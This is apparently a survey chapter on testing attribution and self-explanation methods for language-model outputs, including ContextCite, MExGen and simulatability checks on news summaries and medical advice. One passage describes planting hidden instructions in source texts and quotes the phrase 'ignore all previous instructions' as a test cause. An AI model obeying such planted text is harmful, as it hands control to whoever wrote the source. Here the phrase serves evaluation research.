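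For generated text, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) treats each new token as a separate classification, with the tokens already written as part of the input. The attribution therefore becomes a table with a score for every combination of input part and output token. Here is an invented part of the table for the council summary, where a positive score means that the input made the word more likely:

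| Input | "7–4" | "close" | "objections" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence about the vote | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 3.0 |
| Paragraph about residents | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Paragraph about road repairs | 1.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Summary written so far | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

The rows imply specific predictions. Without the paragraph about residents, for example, the model should be much less likely to write "objections" but no less likely to write "7–4". The totals imply much less specific predictions because they don't show which words each part of the input affects. In the totals, the sentence about the vote and the paragraph about residents look equally important, and the paragraph about road repairs seems to have no effect because its positive and negative scores cancel out.

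Researchers often use such totals anyway, because the full table for a long article and its summary would have thousands of cells. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) computes one score per input token for the log-probability of the whole output, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. With gradient-times-input, each score equals the sum of that token's row in the table. *Inseq* (2023), which describes a software toolkit for these attributions, calls combining scores an often overlooked step and suggests grouping them by sentence for summaries. This shrinks the table without merging the whole output into one total.

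Adding scores across tokens also assumes that the scores are on the same scale. *Usable XAI* (2024) cites evidence that scores for different output words are not inherently comparable. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) found that scores were largest for the first one or two generated tokens and then shrank steadily. The total may therefore mostly reflect the opening words of a summary, such as "The council", which would suit almost any article about a council meeting.

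A further difficulty, shown in the bottom row of the table, is that the words a model has already written are both output and input. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a translation in which the model has written "Le chien est" and the next word is "noir". Those three words help to predict "noir", so they can rightly get high scores in an explanation of why the model wrote it next, but an explanation of where its meaning came from should point to the English word "black".

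*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) averages the scores over all the generated tokens and discards those for words already written. In the council example, discarding them would remove the row with the highest total and hide indirect effects. The sentence about the vote may lead the model to write "voted", which then makes "7–4" more likely, but the score of 2.0 measures only the sentence's direct effect on "7–4".

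Even the full table describes only the summary the model originally wrote. If the tester deletes the paragraph about residents and the model writes a new summary about the roads, that summary may have no word to compare with "objections". The tester can keep the columns by holding the original summary fixed and measuring how probable each of its words is given the edited article, but the model might no longer write that summary.

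## Scoring how much a generated text has changed

A tester who removes a paragraph from the article about Mill Lane library can measure the effect on the model's summary in two ways. The tester can keep the original summary and calculate how much less probable it has become, or have the model write a new summary and compare the two texts. Researchers have built attribution methods on both kinds of score, and the choice between them can change which parts of the article look important.

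### Fixed replies and new replies

A fixed-reply score is the fall in the log-probability of the original text:

drop = log p(R | C) − log p(R | C′)

Here R is the original reply, C is the source text and C′ is the edited source. The model generates nothing new, so sampling adds no noise to the score. The score also detects shifts in probability that a single new reply might not show. However, if the edit makes the model prefer "shut" to "close", an original summary that uses "close" becomes less probable, even though a new summary would have the same meaning.

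To calculate the drop, a tester needs the probability of every token in the original reply, including tokens that the edit has made very unlikely. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, point out that an interface listing only the most likely tokens may not be enough, because an edit can push the original token off the list.

Comparing a new reply with the original requires only the two texts, and usually a second model to judge them:

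| Score | What it detects | What it can miss | Access to the explained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the original reply | Small shifts in the probability of each word | What the model would write instead | Probabilities of chosen tokens |
| Word overlap, such as ROUGE or BLEU | Changes in words and phrases | That a paraphrase has the same meaning | Text only |
| Embedding similarity | Changes of subject | A small change that reverses the meaning | Text only |
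| Entailment | Lost or contradicted statements | Changes of tone or emphasis | Text only |

Entailment scores depend on which text comes first. Suppose the new summary is "The council voted to close Mill Lane library". The original summary, which also gave the vote count and the residents' objections, entails the new one but isn't entailed by it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculate the probability of entailment in both directions and take the geometric mean. With probabilities of 0.98 and 0.10, the result is √(0.98 × 0.10), or about 0.31.

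### How an average hides one large change

Suppose the model writes a 40-token summary that includes the surname of the councillor who proposed the closure. The summary has a log-probability of −20. When the tester removes the only sentence that gives the surname, the log-probability falls to −44. The surname, which is a single token, accounts for 15 of the 24 units:

| Part of the summary | Total fall | Fall per token | How many times less probable each token became |
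|---|---|---|---|
| Surname (1 token) | 15 | 15 | 3.3 million |
| Other words (39 tokens) | 9 | 0.23 on average | 1.26 |
| Whole summary (40 tokens) | 24 | 0.60 on average | 1.82 |

The edit made one word almost impossible and barely affected the rest of the summary, but an edit that lowered every token's log-probability by 0.60, perhaps by changing the model's style, would get the same average score. The average also depends on length. In a 400-token summary, the same total fall of 24 would be only 0.06 per token.

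Dividing each drop by the reply's length doesn't change how source sentences rank for that reply, because the length is the same for every drop. But when a study averages over many replies, totals give long replies more weight, while dividing by length makes a lost name count for less in a long reply than in a short one.

Neither figure measures how different a new summary would be. Without the surname, the model might write the same summary with "a councillor" in place of the name.

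Scoring each token or sentence separately would show where the text changed. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) does this by calculating the probability of a chosen statement given the source and the preceding part of the reply. Including the earlier part of the reply can hide the source of repeated information. If the second sentence of a summary repeats a surname from the first, the model can copy it from there, so removing the source sentence that contains the surname may hardly affect the second sentence's score.

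### Predicting the drop with a linear model

ContextCite applies LIME's approach to fixed-reply scores, using sentences of the source text as the units. It removes random sets of sentences, for example 32 times, and each time calculates the probability p of the original statement. It then fits a linear model that predicts log(p / (1 − p)) from which sentences were present. Unlike LIME, ContextCite gives no extra weight to altered copies of the source text that are close to the original.

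The fitting method, the lasso, penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, Llama 3 8B answered a question about Antarctica's weather from a text of 98 sentences. The 32 runs were enough to identify two sentences that mattered, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects.

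Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate attributions with two measures. The top-k log-probability drop removes the k highest-scoring sentences and measures how much the log-probability of the generated text falls, so it is an unbounded version of comprehensiveness for generated text. The linear datamodeling score tests how well the attributions predict the effect of removing random sets of sentences. It is the rank correlation between the summed scores of the remaining sentences and the actual probabilities.

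Suppose sentences A, B and C have scores of 8, 5 and 1. The predicted totals are 9 for keeping A and C, 8 for A alone, 6 for B and C, and 1 for C alone. If the actual probabilities fall in the same order, the correlation is 1. If keeping B and C preserves the reply better than keeping A alone, two neighbouring ranks swap and the correlation is 0.8.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini on two question-answering datasets and one news summarization dataset, using up to 1,000 examples from each. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradient norms, embedding similarity and leave-one-out, which is erasure applied to whole sentences. Attention came close to ContextCite for Llama but did poorly for Phi-3-mini.

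Later work has kept these measures. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the top-k drop unchanged. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) averages the drop over the reply's tokens and adds a BERTScore measure.

### Explaining models that return only text

Monteiro Paes and colleagues designed their method, MExGen, to work with or without access to a model's probabilities. An attribution method needs a number to explain, so they use functions called scalarizers to turn each output into one. They compare six:

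- the average log-probability of the original reply, which is the only one that needs the explained model's probabilities
- the cosine similarity between embeddings of the two replies
- BERTScore, which matches the tokens of one reply with similar tokens in the other, taking context into account
- BARTScore, the average log-probability that a second model gives to the original reply after reading the new one
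- SUMM, a close relative of BARTScore that uses a summarisation model and follows an example in the SHAP software
- the log-odds of entailment between the two replies

MExGen then works from large units of text to small ones. It first scores whole sentences and rescales the scores to run from −1 to 1. It splits a sentence into phrases or words only if the sentence is among the top k and its rescaled score reaches a threshold. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 become 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. If k is 3 and the threshold is one third, MExGen splits only the first two sentences. It then scores the new mixture of whole sentences and smaller units.

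This saves many runs of the model. In an article with 30 sentences of eight phrases each, removing every phrase in turn would take 240 runs. Removing each sentence in turn takes 30 runs, and if MExGen then splits three of the sentences, the second round has 27 sentences and 24 phrases to remove, for a total of 81 runs. The drawback is that when two sentences state the same fact, MExGen might split neither.

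Monteiro Paes and colleagues combined this procedure with three ways of calculating scores: leave-one-out, C-LIME and L-SHAP. C-LIME is a version of LIME that removes at most two or three units at a time and uses far fewer runs than usual. L-SHAP is a version of SHAP that considers only neighbouring units. They compared these with PartitionSHAP, the SHAP software's method for long texts, which they gave at least as many runs.

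To test an attribution, they removed the units with the highest scores per token until 20% of the text was gone, and measured the area under the curve of the resulting change. XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail are datasets of news articles to summarise, and SQuAD has questions about short passages. Higher is better, and the figures are comparable only within a row:

| Dataset | Explained model | Score used | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
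|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | DistilBART | Log-probability | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| XSUM | Flan-UL2 | SUMM | 17.2 | 17.4 | 16.7 | 13.7 |
| XSUM | Llama 3 8B | SUMM | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | DistilBART | Log-probability | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Flan-UL2 | SUMM | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Llama 3 8B | SUMM | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
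| SQuAD | Flan-T5-Large | Log-probability | 62.7 | 61.1 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| SQuAD | Llama 3 8B | SUMM | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

All three versions of MExGen beat PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight rows. The leave-one-out version scores close to the other two throughout, so most of the advantage seems to come from how MExGen divides the text, with the more elaborate calculations adding little.

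Monteiro Paes and colleagues also asked two models to rank the parts of an article that mattered most to their own summaries. For Granite 3.3 8B on XSUM, the self-ranking scored 9.5 and C-LIME 18.9 with log-probability as the measure, and 12.4 and 15.4 with BARTScore. The gap was smallest for the much larger DeepSeek-V3 on CNN/Daily Mail, where the self-ranking scored 13.5 and C-LIME 14.1.

### How people rated the explanations

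In a user study, 88 machine-learning practitioners from one technology company compared highlighted versions of XSUM articles and judged which highlights better explained how DistilBART had produced its summary. They chose the BERTScore highlights over the log-probability ones by 57% to 35%, and the rest saw no difference. They also preferred the BERTScore highlights, by 64% to 31%. The study didn't cover question answering.

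Participants also rated C-LIME above L-SHAP, although the two had nearly equal automatic scores. The study found no significant difference in ratings between C-LIME and PartitionSHAP, whose automatic scores on these articles were far apart (13.6 and 9.4). If anything, participants favoured PartitionSHAP over L-SHAP, the reverse of the automatic ranking.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings measure plausibility. The participants didn't see what the model wrote when parts of the article were missing, so their preference for BERTScore doesn't show that testing works as well without probabilities.

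### Regenerating from the selected sentences

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) tests attributions by generating new replies from parts of the prompt. Its own attribution method uses two small networks. The first is trained on 20,000 of the explained model's replies to output a number, called an energy, that is low when a prompt and reply belong together and high when they are mismatched. The second is trained to select prompt sentences so that the selected sentences have low energy with a chosen sentence of the reply and the remaining ones have high energy.

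Once trained, this interpreter makes no further calls to the explained model. A version of LIME that Rezaee and colleagues adapted for text-only access makes 1,000 calls per prompt, so after 20 prompts it has made as many calls as it took to train the interpreter.

Rezaee and colleagues turned tables of facts about people into short sentences and asked a model to write a biography from those facts alone. The model then wrote one new biography from the sentences an attribution had selected and another from the remaining sentences. An entailment model scored how well each new text supported a chosen sentence from the original biography. They call the first text's score sufficiency and the second's comprehensiveness. Lower comprehensiveness is better here, because it measures how much support remains after the selected sentences are removed. The final score is the difference between the two.

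For Llama 3.1 8B, the trained interpreter had a sufficiency of 0.620 and a comprehensiveness of 0.512, for a gap of 0.108. The target sentence therefore seemed to change fairly little even without the sentences that supposedly produced it. Rezaee and colleagues suggest that the model can fill in plausible text from memory.

Another possible explanation is the scoring formula, e / (e + c), where e is the entailment model's probability of entailment and c is its probability of contradiction. The formula leaves out the probability of "neutral". Suppose the new biography omits the birth date. The correct label is neutral, and the model might give it a probability of 0.98, with 0.015 for entailment and 0.005 for contradiction. The score would then be 0.75, which wrongly suggests that the new biography keeps most of the missing sentence.

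Errors in the original reply can also lower the score. In one example, the facts gave a baseball player's birth year as 1969, but Llama wrote 1968, so a new biography with the correct year would contradict the original. A third biography, written from the complete prompt, would show how much of the difference is ordinary variation between runs.

The gap also favours attributions that select more sentences. An attribution that selected the whole prompt would have high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness, because removing the selected sentences would leave nothing. The random baseline selected few sentences, which helps explain its gap of −0.244. Comparing selections of the same size would avoid this bias, as Huang and Chan's correction does for retained words.

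### Whether the ranking depends on the score

Rezaee and colleagues calculated the gap in three ways. Besides entailment, they used the cosine similarity between the target sentence and the closest sentence in the new text, and the log-probability of the original sentence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. These are the gaps for Llama 3.1 8B:

| How the prompt sentences were selected | Entailment | Cosine similarity | Log-probability |
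|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, text-only version | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked which mattered | 0.120 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Trained interpreter | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Llama itself, asked which mattered | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Matching words and names | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

The ranking of methods in this table depends on the score. Simple word matching is next to last under entailment but first by a wide margin under log-probability. The biographies copy names and numbers from the prompt, so sentences that share words with the reply are especially good at preserving its exact wording.

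Rezaee and colleagues report similar results for Gemma 2 9B, but these add little confirmation because they differ from the other model's results by suspiciously regular amounts. Under entailment, Gemma's sufficiency is exactly 0.180 higher with four different methods, and its comprehensiveness is exactly 0.060 higher with the same four. Independent experiments would be very unlikely to produce this pattern.

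In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared four attribution methods on Llama 3.1 8B. They masked up to 20% of the context in 350 SQuAD questions, starting with either the tokens a method ranked highest or those it ranked lowest, and measured how much the output changed. The four methods ranked in the same order whether they used the model's output scores, perplexity (how improbable a text is), ROUGE, BLEU or semantic similarity to measure the change, although the top two were too close to separate on any measure. The prompts asked for short answers, which leave little room for paraphrase, so the scores were less likely to differ than they would be with summaries.

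The order did change when Lan and colleagues measured how well each attribution located the correct answer in the passage, which is closer to a test of plausibility.

The choice of score also affects the attribution. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the rankings of text units that MExGen produced with different scalarizers. In their two main comparisons, rankings based on log-probability had correlations of only 0.43 to 0.58 with those based on text alone, while the text-only rankings had correlations of 0.68 to 0.95 with one another. Rankings can differ even when the scores are for the same token. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* reports correlations of 0.47 to 0.62 between gradient attributions for a token's raw score, its probability and its log-probability.

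*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree. This is more useful if the tester also decides which kind of change matters. For example, a lawyer checking whether a summary still contains a contractual duty needs an entailment score, whatever the other measures show.

### When the same score builds and judges an attribution

ContextCite learns from how removing sentences changes a reply's probability, and both of its evaluation measures also depend on that change. This puts attention and embedding similarity at a disadvantage, because they don't use this information. Leave-one-out benefits most. As Cohen-Wang and colleagues note, no method can beat it on the top-1 drop, because that test only repeats the measurement leave-one-out already makes.

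The comparison is still informative, because a linear model fitted to 32 random removals could easily fail to predict the effects of other removals, and its linear datamodeling score would then be low. A good score is evidence that the attribution predicts how removals affect the original wording, but not that it predicts what the model would write instead.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested how much it matters whether the same scalarizer is used to build and judge attributions, by building them with each scalarizer and judging them with others. Attributions generally did best when the two matched, although those built from log-probability did well under every score. The researchers also compared C-LIME attributions built from BERTScore with PartitionSHAP attributions built from log-probability. C-LIME did better for DistilBART on XSUM and Flan-T5 on SQuAD even when both were judged by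 log-probability, so its advantage there can't come from being judged by the score it was built from.

The third such comparison, for Llama 3 on CNN/Daily Mail, is much weaker evidence because the score used to build the attributions (BARTScore) was so similar to the score used to judge them (SUMM). Both came from the same small summarisation model, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.95 in the XSUM comparison.

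Rezaee and colleagues try to avoid circularity by making entailment their main measure. They also built their text-only LIME from BERTScore rather than cosine similarity, which would have given it an unfair advantage on the cosine test. But BERTScore also compares embeddings, and LIME still had the highest cosine result. Their own interpreter uses the same embedding model as the cosine test, but this probably helped little, since the interpreter's gap was 0.023.

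Another version of LIME, built from the log-probability of the original sentence, gave a more informative result. Its entailment gap for Llama was 0.149, higher than the 0.131 for the text-only version. Attributions built from the scores of a fixed reply can therefore also predict changes in new replies.

Changing the score doesn't help if all the tests miss the same thing. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) considers a model that answers a programming question with the help of a document but already knows the answer from training. Removing the relevant passage has almost no effect, so removal-based attribution gives the passage a low score, and a removal test then confirms that score.

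One proposal is to measure whether the model answers correctly, using a model that wasn't trained on the relevant facts. Suppose its accuracy is 40% without any context, 60% with all of it, 55% with only the top-ranked passages and 50% with those passages removed. The top passages alone recover 15 of the 20 percentage points that the full context adds, and removing them loses 10. As fractions of the 20 points, these are 0.75 and 0.50, and their geometric mean gives a score of 0.61.

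This measure still requires removing passages, and it needs questions with correct answers, so it wouldn't work for most summaries. It also assumes that a passage deserves a high score if it supports the answer, even when the model would have given that answer without it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that support a statement from sources that cause the model to generate it. ContextCite is designed to find the second kind, so it should give a low score to a passage that supports the answer but didn't change it.

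A tester can avoid much of the circularity by planting a cause in the source text, because the tester then knows the right answer without relying on a removal score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in source texts that made the model give an undesirable reply, and ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95% of the time. But an instruction such as "ignore all previous instructions" has a far larger effect than most sentences in a news article, so finding it is much easier than ranking the sentences behind an ordinary summary.

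## Checking whether predicted content appears in summaries and medical advice

Limpijankit and colleagues check more directly whether a text has changed in the way an explanation implied, which a score for how much it has changed can't show. They break a model's explanation into pieces of content, give the model a new input that contains those pieces, and count how many appear in the new output. They tried this on news summaries and answers to medical questions, and presented the results at a conference on language generation in October 2025.

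### From a set of outputs to a checklist

Limpijankit and colleagues use these pieces, the atomic units, to approximate the set of outputs that an explanation leads a reader to expect. If a unit is present in the new input, it should also be present in the new output:

h(x′) = {o : every unit that is in both e and x′ is also in o}

Here e is the explanation, x′ is the new input and o is a possible output. Two further formulas turn this into a score, where M(x′) is the model's actual output:

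- simulatability = 1 if every unit of e is in x′, and 0 otherwise
- precision = the number of units of e that are in M(x′) / the number of units in e

Suppose a model explains its summary of the council meeting by listing what a summary should include: the main decision, who made it, when it takes effect, how the people affected reacted, and what it costs or saves. In the new article, a school board in Ashby votes to end Friday classes from September, parents protest, and the board expects to save £300,000. The model writes, "Ashby's school board will end Friday classes from September, despite protests from parents."

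| Atomic unit | In the new article | In the new summary |
|---|---|---|
| Main decision | yes | yes |
| Who made it | yes | yes |
| When it takes effect | yes | yes |
| Reaction of the people affected | yes | yes |
| Cost or saving | yes | no |

The article contains all five units, so it is simulatable. The summary contains four of them, so precision is 4/5, or 0.8.

This working formula is more lenient than the definition it replaces. Under the definition, a prediction succeeds only if the output belongs to the expected set, so a summary that omits the saving would score 0. An average precision of 0.8 therefore means that, on average, 80% of the expected content appeared, not that 80% of the predictions were correct. Every summary could lack one unit in five, or four summaries in five could be complete and the rest contain nothing expected.

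The rule for simulatability is stricter than the definition of simulatability. If the article gave no figure for the saving, a reader would still expect the other four units in the summary, but the tester would discard the article.

Medical explanations need a different checklist because the advice doesn't repeat the patient's symptoms. Limpijankit and colleagues sort the units into patient information, which must appear in the new question, and suggestions, which should appear in the new advice. In one case, the patient's white blood cell count was slightly above normal, and the explanation suggested monitoring the count and possibly repeating the test. The new question came from someone with the same result and mild fatigue. The annotators found both suggestions in the model's reply, so precision was 1.

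### Design

The articles came from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, and the medical questions from Taiwan e-Hospital, a health website where members of the public ask for advice. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, did everything except the final checking:

1. It summarises an article or answers a question, and explains its output. It writes the explanation first in one version of the prompt and last in the other.
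2. It reads the explanation and writes three new articles or questions to which the explanation should apply.
3. It splits the explanation into atomic units.
4. It responds to the new inputs, using the same prompt as in the first step.
5. Student annotators, three for each task, mark whether each unit is present in the new input and in the new output.

The new inputs are written from scratch rather than edited from the old ones. According to one explanation, the summariser should begin with an "event of accession and the entity involved", so GPT-4 Turbo invented articles in which Kiribati joins the United Nations, Catalonia declares independence and Scotland leaves the United Kingdom. Every new article is supposed to contain all the units, so the test never measures the effect of removing one. It can show that the model includes the kinds of content it listed, but not that this content explains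 why the original summary came out as it did.

The prompts also set very different requirements for the explanations. News explanations had to give abstract themes, and the prompt included a warning of a heavy penalty for revealing the article's topic. Medical explanations had to include the patient's details and several specific next steps.

### Results with human annotators

| Task | Explanation written | Generality | Precision |
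|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Before the summary | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | After the summary | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical advice | Before the advice | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical advice | After the advice | 0.26 | 0.59 |

The differences between the two tasks are statistically significant, while those between explanations written before and after the output are not.

Generality again measures how varied the simulatable inputs are, here based on the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Much of the gap in generality follows from the prompts, because an explanation that is not allowed to reveal its topic will apply to articles on many topics. Changing the topic also raises the score more than changing the structure. Limpijankit and colleagues noticed that many of the invented articles scored as diverse even though they followed the same pattern, such as a headline, the time and place,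 and then a quotation.

The earlier steps worked much better for news than for medical advice. GPT-4 Turbo split 25 of 26 news explanations correctly (96%) but only 17 of 30 medical ones (57%). The annotators judged 74 of 76 new articles and 52 of 90 medical questions simulatable, although the published breakdown of the articles adds up to 78. Nearly all the rejected medical questions contained between 40% and 80% of the required details. The instructions may partly explain this. They show GPT-4 Turbo an example question about a dripping nose that omits two details from the explanation it is meant to match, the sneezing and the changing colour of the mucus.

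Annotators agreed more on medicine, where the average kappa between pairs of students was 0.74, than on news, where it was 0.54. Abstract units are harder to judge. The instructions for automatic annotation include an example in which a summary contains "aggregated statistics" because it mentions six kidney patients, and another in which a summary lacks "milestone event and its date" because it gives the event without the date. An annotator who was stricter about the first unit or more lenient about the second would score the same summary differently.

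### The larger automatic run

GPT-4 Turbo's annotations agreed with the students' about as well as the students agreed with one another on news (an average kappa of 0.61) and slightly less well on medicine (0.65). Limpijankit and colleagues therefore used it as the annotator for a larger comparison of three models, with 50 explanations per setting and five new inputs for each. The table gives the precision and, in brackets, the number of simulatable inputs out of 250:

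| Explained model | News, explained before | News, explained after | Medicine, explained before | Medicine, explained after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.93 (189) | 0.84 (173) | 0.48 (55) | 0.66 (78) |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 (160) | 0.78 (193) | 0.46 (103) | 0.65 (122) |
| Llama 3 | 0.74 (172) | 0.66 (153) | 0.56 (69) | 0.66 (110) |

News again scored higher than medicine, except for the explanations Llama 3 wrote after its output, which scored equally well on both. Generality was between 0.59 and 0.67 for news and close to 0.20 for medicine.

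For news, all three models scored higher when they explained first. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that planning a summary step by step suits the task, but the human annotators' scores for GPT-4 Turbo were higher when it explained afterwards. The opposite pattern in medicine may come from the prompts. A model that explains first has to list several next steps and then give a concise suggestion, so it may drop some steps for brevity, whereas a model that explains afterwards comments on steps it has already recommended. Scoring the original advice against its own explanation, with no new question involved, would show how much precision is lost to dropped steps.

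Many inputs did not count toward the score. Only 61% to 77% of the new articles were simulatable, compared with 97% in the human study, possibly because GPT-4 Turbo is a stricter judge than the students. The range for medicine was 22% to 49%, and only 24 of the 50 explanations contributed to the score in each of Claude's two medical settings. An explanation with two symptoms is easier to match in full than one with seven, so the medical figures probably reflect the simpler cases.

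### Why medical advice scores lower

Limpijankit and colleagues distinguish skill-based tasks from knowledge-based ones. Summarising an article is mainly a skill, because the model selects from content that is all in the input. Medical advice depends on knowledge from training that connects symptoms to treatments, and an explanation may state little of it. They conclude that models describe their own behaviour better on skill-based tasks, and that this kind of test may be more suitable for those tasks.

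An explanation may not make clear which symptom led to which recommendation. For example, it might list a persistent runny nose, frequent sneezing and a duration of three months, then recommend an endoscopy and a saline rinse. A reader can't tell from this what the model would recommend for a patient who has only two of the three symptoms. The test discards such cases, which is one reason so few questions are left.

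Adding a small detail can also change the advice. In an example from Limpijankit and colleagues, a model might advise someone who sometimes has chest pain during exercise to work out less intensely and warm up thoroughly. If the person adds that they recently started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might tell them to stop taking it or reduce the dose. The second question contains every symptom in the first, so it counts as simulatable. Neither of the expected suggestions appears in the new answer, so precision is 0.

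That score is unfair to the explanation. A doctor who recommended a longer warm-up because of chest pain could give different advice to a patient who took a stimulant without contradicting that reason. The checklist is valid only if new information never cancels an expectation. This is roughly true of summaries, since an article with an extra paragraph still has the same key event, but it is often false of advice. In the yes/no version, people judged whether the explanation entailed an answer, so they could have rejected the question about caffeine.

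Errors in splitting the explanations can lower the score too. One explanation concerned a patient with chest tightness, phlegm, stomach trouble and anxiety. GPT-4 Turbo left anxiety out of the list of symptoms, but two of the three suggestions it extracted were to address psychological factors and to consider cognitive behavioural therapy. A new question with all the listed symptoms and no mention of anxiety would pass as simulatable. If the model then sensibly recommended only the third item, a gastrointestinal examination, precision would be 1/3 because of this omission rather than a fault in the explanation.

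The comparison therefore can't show that models explain skills better than knowledge. There is only one task of each kind, and the tasks differ in how abstract the explanations are, how accurately GPT-4 Turbo splits them, and whether the input and output use the same units. Swapping the prompts would help separate these causes. An abstract medical explanation, such as "recommend a specialist and a way to relieve the symptoms", would probably be very precise, and a specific explanation of a summary would probably apply to few other articles.

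### What a reader would expect without the explanation

Almost any summary of the Ashby article would mention the main decision and who made it. A reader would predict both without seeing the explanation, so finding them in a summary is little evidence for the explanation. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, raise this as a general problem with such tests, because it is hard to ensure that people predict from the explanation rather than from what they already know. The precision figures for news and medicine are not compared with a baseline of predictions made without the explanation.

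Suppose the five units appear in 98%, 95%, 72%, 60% and 50% of the model's summaries of articles that contain them, regardless of the explanation it gave. These rates average 75%, so a precision of 0.80 would be only five percentage points better than a forecast based on the rates alone, out of a possible 25.

There is some evidence that models have strong habits in choosing what to include in summaries. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) had 13 models summarise texts in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, and tracked which facts remained at shorter lengths. In summaries of clinical trials, the models included the study's focus and the condition treated even at ten words, but mostly left out the study design below 100 words. Different models made broadly similar choices, and models from the same family did not consistently agree more than models from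 different families. A reader of one model's summaries could therefore predict a good deal of another's, at least for these texts, which were scientific papers and meeting transcripts rather than news.

The same study found that the models' choices matched experts' ratings of importance only weakly. A reader who predicts a summary's content from their own sense of what matters would therefore be a weaker baseline than one who has seen other summaries, and testers should state which baseline the explanation has to outperform. The models' own ratings of each topic's importance did not match what they included either. This is a reason to doubt that a precision of 0.8 or 0.9 reflects accurate self-knowledge, since a generic description of a good summary might score just as high.

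A tester could estimate the baseline without readers by scoring each new summary against the model's explanation for an unrelated article, using only units that the new article contains. If the mismatched explanations also scored about 0.8, the original ones would have contributed nothing specific. The tester could also use explanations from other models for comparison, as Mayne and colleagues did in their yes/no study.

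Step 4 of the design makes this comparison especially important because the prompt for every summary includes the same worked examples, which list elements such as a key decision, the main outcomes and relevant quotations. These examples influence both the explanation of the old article and the summary of the new one, so the two could match even if the model can't accurately describe how it summarises.

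Later studies have added baselines but mostly moved away from long outputs. Mayne and colleagues allowed only two possible answers, and Poché and colleagues studied classifiers. In an online summary of their work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues say that the use of inputs written by a language model is an important difference between Limpijankit and colleagues' study and their own. On open-ended prompts, Karvonen and colleagues found that explanations from models without special training gave simulators no advantage over the conversation alone, so adding a baseline can change a study's conclusion.

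### Content that nobody predicted

Precision falls only when expected units are missing. The Ashby summary would still score 0.8 if it had also included a board member's home address or a false claim that the school was closing. Neither precision nor generality penalizes an explanation for what it leaves out. An explanation consisting only of "include the key event" would score high on both, because it would apply to nearly every news article and nearly always be right, but a reader would learn almost nothing from it.

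The formula also favours long summaries. An article counts as simulatable only if it contains all the units, so a model that copied the whole article would always get a perfect score. Differences between models' scores may partly reflect how much content they fit into a summary. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, GPT-4o's 200-word summaries of clinical trials covered 81% of the tracked content and Llama 3.1's covered 71%, although the summaries were similar in length. A gap of that size could explain much of the difference between GPT-4 and Llama 3 in the news results, even if their explanations were equally accurate.

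Scores for short answers can penalise extra content. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* reports both F1 and exact matches for its questions about Wikipedia passages. F1 combines the share of predicted words that appear in the model's answer with the share of the answer's words that the simulator predicted. If a simulator predicts "El Temür" and the model answers "El Temür and Kusala", the shares are 1 and 0.5, and F1 is 0.67. Step-by-step reasoning raised F1 by 22 to 27 points, slightly more than it raised exact matches.

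For summaries, a tester could do the same with atomic units instead of words. Suppose the Ashby summary contained eight units, including four of the five that the explanation predicted. The share of predicted units that appeared would be 0.8, the share of the summary's units that were predicted would be 0.5, and F1 would be 0.62. An explanation can be true without covering everything, so a low second share does not show that it is false. The second share is most useful for finding content that a model regularly includes but never mentions in its explanations.

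Atomic units also don't capture everything an explanation claims. Many of the news explanations give an order, with phrases such as "start by" and "next", but the annotators check only whether each element is present. Claims about what the model leaves out, such as minor figures, can't be tested because the formula treats every unit as something the output should contain.

### The check that scored 1.00

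To validate the procedure, Limpijankit and colleagues put the original explanation in the prompt and had the model respond to the new inputs again. Precision rose to 1.00. They conclude that the test measures how well a model follows its explanation, and that the low medical scores come from the model's behaviour rather than the evaluation's design.

The result shows that a perfect score is possible. The annotators can find the expected content when the output contains it, so a failure to match differently worded texts is unlikely to explain a precision of 0.5.

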